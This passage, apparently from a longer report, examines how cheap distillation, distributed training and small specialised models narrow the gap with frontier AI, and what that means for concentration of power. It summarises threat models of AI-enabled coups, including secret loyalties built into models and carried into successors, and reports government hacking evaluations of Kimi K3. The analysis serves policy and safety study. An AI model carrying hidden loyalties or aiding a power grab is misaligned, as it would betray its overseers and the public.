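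Distillation can also make a very small model useful. In *mini-coder*, Dominguez describes two small models that learned programming from a larger one. The 4-billion-parameter version fixed 26.8 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 4.0 percent for Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary model of that size. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model fixed 33.2 percent. With 100 attempts at each problem, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 60.2 percent at least once, and the Qwen coding model solved 67.4 percent. Dominguez made the small models so that researchers without several GPUs could study how coding agents learn, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that a larger model taught them.

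Copying a frontier model would take far more text. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel guessed a trillion tokens, though he said he had no idea whether that was right. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens, a trillion would cost $25 million. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of extracting 150,000 exchanges from Claude and Moonshot AI of extracting 3.4 million. If each exchange held 10,000 tokens, Moonshot's would total 34 billion tokens and cost less than $1 million at the same price.

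Dwarkesh doubts that companies can prevent this. They already hide their models' reasoning, but a customer can ask the model to write out its thinking as part of the answer. Coding agents edit files and run commands on the customer's computer, where the customer can record everything. A company that sells a coding product built on someone else's model also sees which version of the code its users finally accept. It can then reward its own model for producing that version, and its model may become better than the original model at that job.

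### Kimi K3 and the Chinese open-weight models

DeepSeek's success encouraged other Chinese companies, some of which began building large models only afterwards. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Willison (2025), observed that many of them roughly matched the best open-weight models within six months. Because some had not spent years on research first, their speed is good evidence that published methods and models make catching up easier.

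Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came closer to the American frontier than any open-weight model before it. It was a large project. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* puts the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports the company's claim that the new design delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. Even if that is true, the ratio doesn't reveal the total cost, and Moonshot used the efficiency to build a much larger model.

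In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz attributes many of K3's gains to its size. He estimates that K3's size is at the upper end of the possible range for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, and thinks it will be a while before Moonshot can make another such jump. He also thinks Moonshot distilled Claude to some extent, but that this is "nothing close to the whole story".

How close K3 came depends on the test. In July, The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reported that K3 scored 57 on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) put it second on a private test of office work, such as spreadsheets and presentations. K3 ranked first in web page design but was far behind in advanced mathematics, according to The Decoder's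 *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

The British and American governments tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and announced the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. The other simulates a 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores for both.

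| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Web-page design, human preference rating | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Office work, rating | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
| General index | 57 | 60 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (expert mathematics) | about 39% | close to 90% (some OpenAI and Anthropic models) |
| ExploitBench | 32.2% | 76.2% (average of leading models) |
| Full control of the target in ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
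| Network break-in, average steps completed | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The two ratings use the Elo system from chess. If they follow the usual scale, a 31-point lead means judges would prefer Fable 5's office work about 54 percent of the time, which is close to a tie. The gaps in mathematics and hacking are much larger. The Decoder suggests that this pattern could be a sign of distillation, since a student model learns best the kinds of work that appear most often in the teacher model's outputs. Moonshot may also simply have put more effort into programming and office work, which its customers pay for.

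K3 also needed a lot of computing to reach some of these scores. Artificial Analysis found that, on the office tasks, it averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Running it privately is difficult because, even compressed to four bits per parameter, the model fills 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of 17 H100s.

### Training over the internet

A group without a data centre can try to combine machines in many places, but it is difficult to send the corrections between distant machines after every training step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, a full set of corrections stored in 32-bit numbers is 40 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than five minutes, far longer than a training step.

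Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 on up to 112 H100s across three continents. Each site trained its own copy for 100 steps before sharing the total change to its weights, and sent that change as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The two methods together cut the traffic between sites by a factor of 400 (100 × 4). The 100 steps took about 38 minutes and the exchange less than eight, so the machines spent 83 percent of their time training.

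Prime Intellect trained a general language model from random parameters, rather than from an existing model, in 42 days. The run used at most 113,000 GPU-hours, worth about $340,000 at $3 an hour. But the model was weak for its date, scoring about the same on a common test of knowledge as the smallest model in Meta's first Llama family, which was almost two years old.

The title of Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, announces a larger attempt, with 72 billion parameters. This model, Covenant-72B, learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens on machines whose owners could join or leave. It scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in July 2023, two years and eight months earlier. By OpenAI's method of counting, the run used

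72 billion × 6 × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Llama 2 70B used 8.4 × 10²³ operations, calculated by the same method, so training over the internet wasted little computing. The internet-trained model was far from the frontier because its contributors had too few chips. Grok 4's training run was about 1,000 times larger.

Epoch AI found a similar gap in late 2025, but also found that internet training was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the frontier. At those rates, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and disappear in about five years. Those rates are unlikely to last that long, because the organisers would have to attract as many chips as the largest companies own. So far the method is useful for groups that want to train an independent model without buying a cluster, but it does not let them overtake a company that has one.

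### Mirendil-Base

Mirendil, a San Francisco startup, has a stronger claim to have built a competitive model cheaply. In October 2026 it announced Mirendil-Base, a coding model. According to Mirendil (2026), one researcher working with AI agents pretrained it from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million in compute.

字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, describes the rules Mirendil set for itself. The researcher and the agents could not use an existing training framework or any inherited code. They wrote the data pipeline, the network design and the training software with general libraries such as PyTorch, and used some open-source projects as examples. The agents produced more than 99 percent of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed the failures. The researcher chose what to try, judged which results to trust and stepped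 in at key points. The model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters.

Mirendil's $10 million figure includes experiments, unlike DeepSeek's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) lists what it covers: the agents' usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final pretraining run. At $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million buys 5 million GPU-hours, less than twice what DeepSeek used for V3's final run alone. The figure is for compute, so it excludes the researcher's pay. It also excludes the further training that turned Mirendil-Base into Fern, the company's model for coding and research.

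Mirendil tested the model by measuring how well it predicts code in seven software repositories outside its training data. The score is a loss, so lower is better. 字母榜 reports that Kimi K3 scored 0.193 and Mirendil-Base 0.222, both better than GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Nvidia's Nemotron-550B-Base.

Scaling laws suggest that closing the 0.029 gap in loss could take several times more compute. If all of the loss were avoidable, Mirendil-Base would have 1.15 times as much avoidable loss as K3. Under the 2022 law, where avoidable loss falls as C^(−0.155) and C is compute, closing the gap would take 1.15^(1/0.155), or about 2.5 times as much compute. If the unavoidable part were 0.1 instead, the ratio would be 0.122 ÷ 0.093, or 1.31, and closing the gap would take almost six times as much compute. These estimates are rough because the unavoidable loss on this test is unknown and the 2022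 law describes ordinary text better than code.

K3's real lead over Mirendil-Base is probably larger than this test shows. Mirendil-Base has only been through pretraining, whereas K3 has also been trained to follow instructions and solve problems. That further training usually makes a model worse at predicting raw text, because it changes which words the model prefers. As 字母榜 points out, K3 won despite this handicap. For the same reason, Mirendil-Base's lead over GLM-5.3 is less impressive if GLM-5.3 was also a further-trained version. The two other models with "Base" in their names are fairer comparisons, and Mirendil-Base beat both. However, they are general models, while Mirendil could spend its whole budget on code.

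Tests of this kind also have technical pitfalls. Magic, another startup, claims its own gain of more than tenfold in pretraining efficiency. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that some of the standard software for running open models miscalculated their probabilities. Models can also learn quirks of the program that prepared their training text, which gives them an unfair advantage on test text from the same program. Mirendil ran its test itself, and a base model's prediction score doesn't show whether the model can deliver working software.

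The test also cannot show how far Mirendil-Base was from the best models. Magic notes that the base versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT are not openly available, so outsiders can make this comparison only with open models. K3 was several months behind the frontier in July. According to Willison (2026), its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was out by 23 October, a day after Mirendil's announcement.

Mirendil used only public data, such as code from GitHub and web pages, and avoided the usual shortcut of training on distilled or synthetic text. The project still depended on stronger models for engineering work. Fern did not exist until Mirendil-Base was finished, so the agents that wrote the code presumably ran on models from larger laboratories. Public code from 2026 also includes a great deal that AI wrote.

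The agents' role is new. Seven months earlier, Clark had described PostTrainBench, a test in which coding agents get ten hours on one H100 to improve a small model. The agents could do the work, "but not as well as humans". Mirendil's result suggests that a skilled researcher can now get much more from agents, though it may be weaker evidence that they can find new methods. METR (2026) warned in July that agents might find good solutions to "textbook" problems without being able to improve highly optimised frontier algorithms. Much of pretraining is well documented, so a team can make a lot of progress by carefully applying known methods.

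The researcher had unusual backing. Mirendil's founders, Neyshabur and Mehta, both came from Anthropic, where Mehta had started the effort to automate AI research, according to *Mirendil* (Hamid, 2026), an article by one of the company's investors. The team has about 20 people, from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The company raised $200 million in June at a valuation of $1 billion, before it had a product (The Next Web, 2026). The project therefore cost at most 5 percent of that round, but few groups could hire such people or afford to lose $10 million on a failed run.

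Mirendil has also grown. It raised another $1 billion in November. In October it was already training two larger models, one with 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters and another with 2 trillion to 10 trillion. The larger of the two was only 19 percent of the way through its training but had almost caught up with the smaller one, which was 80 percent done. Mirendil was founded to make model-building cheap, but it found, as others have, that a larger run gives a better model.

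### A specialised model on one GPU

A team can save far more by giving up generality. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, smaller than GPT-2, that solved about 76 percent of a public set of visual puzzles. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one H100, which costs about $13 at $3 an hour.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Many large language models have scored in the same range as Cognizant's, at far greater expense.

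Cognizant built the puzzle's structure into the model. Its vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for punctuation, and each token carries its row and column, which show which cells are neighbours. The team made more training examples by recolouring, rotating and enlarging the grids. Training the model to predict four tokens ahead instead of one raised the score from about 70 to 76 percent. To answer a puzzle, the program solves several rotated or recoloured versions, reverses those changes in the answers and keeps the two it scores as most likely. The puzzle counts as solved if either is right.

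The training didn't use a stronger model. The cost includes training from scratch, which most published ARC-AGI costs leave out, but not the research. Cognizant originally built the model as a supporting part of an effort to train a scoring function to guide an evolutionary search, which worked less well than it had hoped.

The success did not carry over even to ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the same puzzles. The model solved about 17 percent of them, and eight models working together solved 22 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. The sets of puzzles may differ slightly, since Cognizant used public ones and ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified OpenAI's score, but that can't explain a gap of nearly 80 points. Cognizant's model also can't read English, whereas Astra can write software and answer questions about law.

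Still, OpenAI's o3 had scored only 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. For a while, a $13 model designed for one kind of puzzle would have beaten the best general models at that puzzle. A hospital or factory with a well-defined problem may never need a larger model.

### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure how far a general model is behind the frontier by its lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a later model that matches it.

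| Follower | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | about 3 months on average | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 months on average since 2023 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| Open models that run on one gaming GPU | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |
| Leading open-weight models | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute, 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | at least 4 months, probably 6 | Zvi, July 2026 |

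The gaming card in the third row costs about $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. K3 would need 44 of these cards, so the best open-weight model is very different from the best model people can run at home.

The British institute's estimate covers DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A shorter lag doesn't mean the gap will soon disappear, although one technology executive interviewed by NDTV concluded that it would. Models now improve faster, so the difference in ability can grow even as the lag in months shrinks. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every seven months. Those tasks are then 2.2 times as long as the ones a follower eight months behind can complete. If the doubling time falls to four months, they are 2.6 times as long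 as the ones a follower five and a half months behind can complete, even though the lag is almost a third shorter. Zvi makes the same point about K3, and notes that K3 fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models in an early, unofficial calculation of Epoch AI's index.

The lag also depends heavily on the test. In July, K3 was ahead of every American model on tests of web-page design but far behind on tests of advanced mathematics. Followers have good reason to train for the well-known tests, and averaging over many of them reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Zvi adds that Moonshot reported K3's scores at its highest effort setting, at which it typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tests.

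In one respect, the tests overstate the gap in hacking ability. The two governments tested the American models with safeguards off, but the public can only use them with safeguards on. K3 helped with attacks without refusing. For someone without special access, a weaker open model that always cooperates may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

The gap in hacking ability may also be closing. In an evaluation that Willison quotes, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 percent of trials, compared with 6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. On this single test, an open-weight model came close to a leading one after about six months.

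A large budget alone doesn't remove the lag. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its general index, Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 and the cheaper Muse Ember at 36. Meta uses almost as much compute as Anthropic, so the difference must come largely from methods, data, people or how Meta divides its chips among projects. Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so K3's score of 57 in July may not be comparable with these.

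Many customers do not need the highest-scoring model. Big Technology reported that Meta's personal assistant, also called Muse, works well without a frontier model. The model behind it cost $4.25 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $50. In data from Ramp, a business payments company, frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53 to 45 percent between early August and early September 2026. Ramp's chief economist said the competition came from other American models, not Chinese or open ones.

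### Models that nobody outside can test

Every lag in the table starts when the leading company releases its model, but the company had the model before then. The distance between the best systems in existence is

true lag = measured lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

OpenAI announced results for o3 in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, but did not release o3 until April 2025. R1 looked like a near match for OpenAI's best public model while OpenAI was already working with a stronger one.

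More recently, in April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. It released the first model of that class for general use, Claude Fable 5, in June. If followers' measured lag is four to seven months counting from June, it is six to nine counting from April, and Anthropic's staff had the model before then. Followers hold models back too, but a company trying to win users with open weights has less reason to wait.

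A company that keeps its best model for internal use also protects it from copying, which delays rivals that need the model's outputs to train their own.

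## What the evidence implies for the concentration of AI power

The fear that a few firms will use AI to dominate everyone else rests on a short argument:

1. Only a few organisations can pay to build the strongest AI.
2. Whoever holds the strongest AI has decisive power over everybody else.
3. So a few organisations will hold decisive power.

The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated assumption that the few can keep equally strong AI out of other hands for long enough to use their advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "decisive" for the advantage of a country that could get its way in every area of power and stay in that position indefinitely. Merely earning more than its rivals would not give a company that kind of advantage.

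Company accounts and data on chip ownership support the claim that few can pay to train frontier AI, since five laboratories use more than a third of the world's AI compute. Training-speed contests provide almost no evidence on that claim, because their organisers choose a target that somebody has already reached. They are more relevant to the unstated assumption that whoever first builds a capability will remain the only one to have it. When the cost of training an ImageNet classifier falls 150-fold in under three years, others can soon afford to train one too. The lags of Kimi K3 and other open-weight models behind the leading models are evidence on the same point for far more capable systems. The contests, scaling laws and accounts do not show whether the strongest AI gives its owner decisive power. Arguments about that rest mainly on what future systems might do.

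### The case for catastrophic concentration

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and workers can strike. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Replacing these people with AI systems would remove that check.

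Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. A leader could train an AI workforce to obey only one person. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into a model, and if that model helped design the next one, the loyalties could carry over to later models and eventually reach military systems. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

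Cheap training would at best remove the part of the danger that comes from exclusive access to advanced AI. A robot army that obeys one president would be just as dangerous if every university could afford to train the same model. Forethought therefore expects a serious risk even if several companies are equally capable, though a much higher one if a single company leads.

Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink as costs rise, as the first project to automate AI research pulls ahead, and as governments merge projects for security. It noted that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A project with a large lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on rivals or sabotaging them. Access to the best models could also narrow inside companies. Researchers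 now need those models to do their jobs, but if AI takes over those jobs, perhaps only executives will still have access.

Events since then have partly contradicted this forecast. In July 2026 Moonshot AI came within three points of the leader on a general index, so the number of companies near the top has not obviously shrunk. But access to the strongest models did narrow for a while, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

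*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts more weight on the economy. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. The leaders of projects that large have to convince those people that the work is at least acceptable. With enough AI workers, a small group could do something as large without convincing anyone. Governments also depend on their citizens' work for taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to serve everybody else.

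In one extreme scenario, a single country or company outgrows the rest of the world. No country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income. If one started at a quarter and grew 30 percent a year while the others grew 3 percent, it would earn 99 percent of the world's income after about 25 years. 80,000 Hours calls such scenarios speculative. This one also requires the leader to keep its AI to itself for that whole time, and no AI developer so far has kept a lead for close to that long.

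80,000 Hours gives reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may never become very good at persuasion or AI research. Voters, the press and everyone else who has power today will try hard to keep it. And a would-be dictator may not dare to rely on an AI that could turn on its owner.

### The case that cheap AI will spread power

Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), an essay from Vox, attributes these valuations partly to a belief that enormous costs protect them from competition, since nobody would give a newcomer hundreds of billions of dollars to catch up. Then, within two months, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba each released a model nearly as capable as the American ones and much cheaper. If cheaper rivals can keep releasing such models, no company can keep the technology or its profits to itself.

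The essay is mostly about profits, which are not the same as power. A firm with thin margins could still own the world's best hacking system. But profits help pay for the next model. If thin margins slowed the growth of the leaders' training budgets, teams with fixed budgets would fall behind more slowly.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI models are becoming commodities. It estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened limits on chip exports. The most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. Two to three months is at the low end of published estimates, and the British government's institute put the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months. Either figure is hard to reconcile with a winner-take-all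 market.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly criticizes the assumption in American policy that a temporary lead will become permanent. It argues that better methods let rivals reach the frontier with far fewer resources. This is true of last year's frontier, but the leader can use the same methods and still gets each new ability first.

Cheap models do most to limit commercial power. Marciniak argues that a company's decisions start to work like private government when its service is essential and hard to replace, its reasoning is hidden, and nobody can review what it does. A business can easily replace its supplier if it can switch to an open-weight model a few months behind the best one. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 came out.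 Cheap models would not help much against a company or an official who planned to use the best model to coerce people.

### Is a lead of a few months enough?

The people who fear concentration most worry about even a short lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

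The same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability when progress speeds up. The length of task that the best models can complete has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as the follower can. If automated research made progress ten times faster, the same six months would contain 15 doublings, a factor of more than 30,000. Nobody knows whether task length would still be a meaningful measure at that point, but the gap in capability would be much larger.

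*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether a lead would turn into dominance quickly. Armed forces have been slow to exploit earlier general-purpose technologies. Progress in robotics has also been comparatively slow, so even an AI that was brilliant at designing weapons might have to wait for factories to build them. The paper also cites diminishing returns from adding compute and data.

These doubts are strongest where one country hopes to overpower another that has nuclear weapons. Seizing power at home may take much less. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, and that a plotter who hacked into autonomous weapons the army already owned would need no new factories. That route exists only if the army has many such weapons, so a government can guard against it in advance. Forethought recommends buying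 military AI from several independent suppliers and letting no single person command enough of it to stage a coup.

### Can weaker models keep the strongest in check?

Forethought accepts that if everybody had the same dangerous abilities, people could keep one another in check, and it would still be hard for a small group to take over a country. It is unclear how far behind the others can be before these checks fail.

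A model several months old does nearly as well as the newest on work with a natural ceiling, but not in a direct contest. In tests by the British and American governments, the leading American models often turned a known flaw in Chrome into full control of the target. Kimi K3 never did, so a defender with only K3 would not have known how exposed the browser was.

To find out whether a company's model has hidden loyalties, an outside auditor needs AI good enough to detect them. Forethought worries that the company's own AI would be so far ahead that no outsider could detect them.

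Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and presents this gap as reassuring. If an open model turned out to be dangerous and the closed ones were reliable, the closed models' makers would have had six months to warn people and prepare. This is a good argument about criminals and runaway AI, but the gap gives no protection against the leading companies themselves, which are the source of the danger in a coup.

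*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* makes a different objection to relying on the spread of AI. As more people gain hacking ability, smaller groups can disrupt a state. Attackers who could never have seized power by force might shut down important systems at the right moment. On this view, spreading strong AI widely protects against a single dominant company but helps a small faction in a country that is already unstable.

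### The number of copies

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it requires chips. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, points out that a company that downloads a model avoids the cost of research but still pays for inference. If each dollar of revenue requires 50 cents of computing, $100 million in revenue requires $50 million of computing, whoever trained the model.

Open models are not always cheaper to run, either. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol costs $30, so K3 loses its price advantage on output if it needs twice as many tokens for the same job. Thompson says it reportedly uses significantly more.

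Moonshot AI's K3 was close to the best model in the world, but the company could not run enough of it to meet demand. According to Liu (2026), in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within two days of the launch, and the company stopped taking new subscriptions.

If AI systems become good enough to replace skilled workers, the number of copies an organisation can run will determine the size of its workforce. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies, assuming each uses no more computation than a human brain. Each copy could work nonstop, about five times as many hours as a person.

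Free models don't equalise this. K3's parameters fill the memory of at least 18 H100s, so a university with 18 could load the model once. A company with OpenAI's fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents could load it nearly 100,000 times. The comparison is rough, because H100-equivalents measure speed, not memory, but it doesn't depend on which company has the better model.

Renting would not close the gap for long. At $3 an hour, an H100 costs about $26,000 a year to rent. If one chip could do the work of a software engineer, employers would pay several times that, and the rental price would rise until small groups could no longer afford many chips. Marciniak adds that a wide choice of models can hide how few companies own the machines that run those models.

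Running more copies can't always make up for a weaker model, since a thousand copies of a model that never solves a problem won't solve it either. The quality of the model probably matters most for finding a new way into a well-defended network. Monitoring a population or running a ministry probably depends mostly on the number of copies, and any fairly good model will do.

### When AI agents do the research

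Howard's maxim that a good experimenter with a slow computer should beat a poor one with a fast computer treats skill and hardware as separate. This is true for people, since a university can have a brilliant student and an old machine. But AI agents run on chips, so a laboratory can get more experimenters by buying more compute. Tadepalli models the supply of AI research labour as the amount of physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. With the same software, a laboratory with ten times the chips therefore has ten times the AI research labour.

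Skill then also matters less per attempt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an agent is worth using even if it is far less likely to succeed on each try than a good human team:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

In a hypothetical example, a team that spends $1 million on a project and succeeds one time in five pays $5 million per success. An AI agent that costs $100 per attempt and succeeds one time in 10,000 costs $1 million per success. But a group with only $10,000 can make just 100 attempts, which gives it about a 1 percent chance of success. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* concludes that strategic advantage may come to depend less on scarce, highly trained people and more on plentiful computing and energy. Making many low-cost attempts works only where somebody can check each one cheaply, as the NanoGPT speedrun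 does with its fixed target, and many scientific questions have no such test.

The best counterargument is that small teams have been short of engineers as well as chips, which may be one reason universities produced few of the inventions that needed little compute. Agents can do the missing engineering work, as they did for the single researcher who pretrained Mirendil-Base. Large laboratories already have engineers, so they gain less from agents.

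Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on whether research can advance without ever-larger experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research output depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, and AI multiplies the labour by ten while the compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Meaning | Research output grows |
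|---|---|---|
| very large | labour can fully replace experiments | 5.5-fold |
| 1 | labour can partly replace experiments | 3.2-fold |
| 0 | every experiment needs both | not at all |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from data on AI companies. Its main model finds that the two are strong substitutes, but a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments puts σ at about zero. The data on research compute and wages were too limited to settle the matter. The two models disagree because they differ on how much researchers can learn from small models. When a method's advantage shrinks with scale, as Muon's did in Wen and colleagues' tests, a laboratory has to run the larger experiment to discover this.

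A laboratory with few chips is at a disadvantage whether or not labour can replace experiments. If it can, the company with the most chips has the most AI systems working as researchers, and better AI gives it better researchers in turn, so its lead could grow suddenly. If every experiment needs compute, the company with the most chips runs the most experiments, and its lead stays roughly in proportion to its hardware.

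Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would speed up on its own, with no increase in chips or human researchers. Better training methods affect the search for further methods in two ways. They make new ones easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with research. The condition is

e₁ + (e₂ × e₃) > 1

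Each e is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. Here e₁ is the effect of existing methods on the discovery of new ones, e₂ is the effect of better methods on AI ability, and e₃ is the effect of AI ability on discovery. In older industries e₁ is well below one because the easy ideas are found first, so any acceleration has to come from e₂ and e₃. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower e₃.

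Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the available data that, for AI progress to become self-sustaining, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. This rough estimate is based on how much faster engineers report working, and it has been rising. They therefore think that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 but could soon be. Until it is, a leader has to keep buying more chips to maintain its advantage.

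### Laws that count training compute

If danger comes from the largest models, regulators can look for the largest training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours this approach because officials can measure compute objectively and act on it early. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, adds that nobody can hide a data centre of the size frontier developers use, since it needs too much power and land. These arguments assume that dangerous models come from a few very large sites. Rahman warns that training spread over many smaller sites could weaken that assumption, and recommends that governments register smaller clusters and track chips.

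| Rule | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | over 10²⁵ FLOP | law presumes "systemic risk"; developer must assess risks, test the model and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53, in force | over 10²⁶ FLOP | developer must publish safety information and report incidents; penalties up to $1 million |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | over 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | developer had to report the run to the government |
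| Four proposed international agreements | over 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP | ban |

The last row comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. The strictest would also monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP. A run of that size would cost between $12,000 and $56,000 at the prices and chip speeds that Denain and Wu assumed, so the rule would cover small companies and university groups. Grok 4's run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceeded every limit except the bans at 10²⁷.

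A fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models each year as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of m each year, after t years a model trained just below the limit will be as capable as one that would need m^t times as much compute today. With m = 3, a developer who stays just under the EU's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP will be able to build in about two years what now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, California's limit. With m = 10, it takes one year.

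In the best-known case against compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed number is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports related work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who showed that developers can reach frontier ability below a threshold, for example by fine-tuning an existing model or by using more compute on each answer. Every current threshold counts only training compute, so inference compute triggers no duties. The EU's law also makes exceptions for models that a company uses only internally, which are the models Forethought worries about.

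Defenders of thresholds mostly grant that compute is an indirect measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats it as a stand-in for ability and risk that can prompt an audit before a run starts. Regulators would use the threshold to choose which developers to examine, and the audit to judge what is dangerous. The European Commission can also change the EU's threshold without a full vote of Parliament, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. Raising it would spare developers whose models have become ordinary, but it would not address dangerous abilities that come to need little compute. No independent body checks the compute that developers report.

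In Overcoming Bias' *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, a rule meant to control every AI above a fixed level of ability would have to cover budgets a thousand times smaller after three years, and Hanson fears it would end up covering most software. Regulators could instead cover only the strongest models at any time, if they trust those models to restrain the rest. Hanson expects even that rule to spread, because holding back the leaders would let more organisations catch up. If nobody holds the leaders back, spending at the frontier keeps rising and a rule covering only the strongest models would continue to apply to a handful of companies.

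A threshold that follows the frontier suits people who mainly fear concentration. It covers the most powerful companies and exempts small teams, which addresses Howard's complaint that strict licensing would entrench the largest firms. It suits people who mainly fear misuse much less, because last year's frontier model is no worse at hacking now than when it was released.

### Cheap AI and dangerous uses

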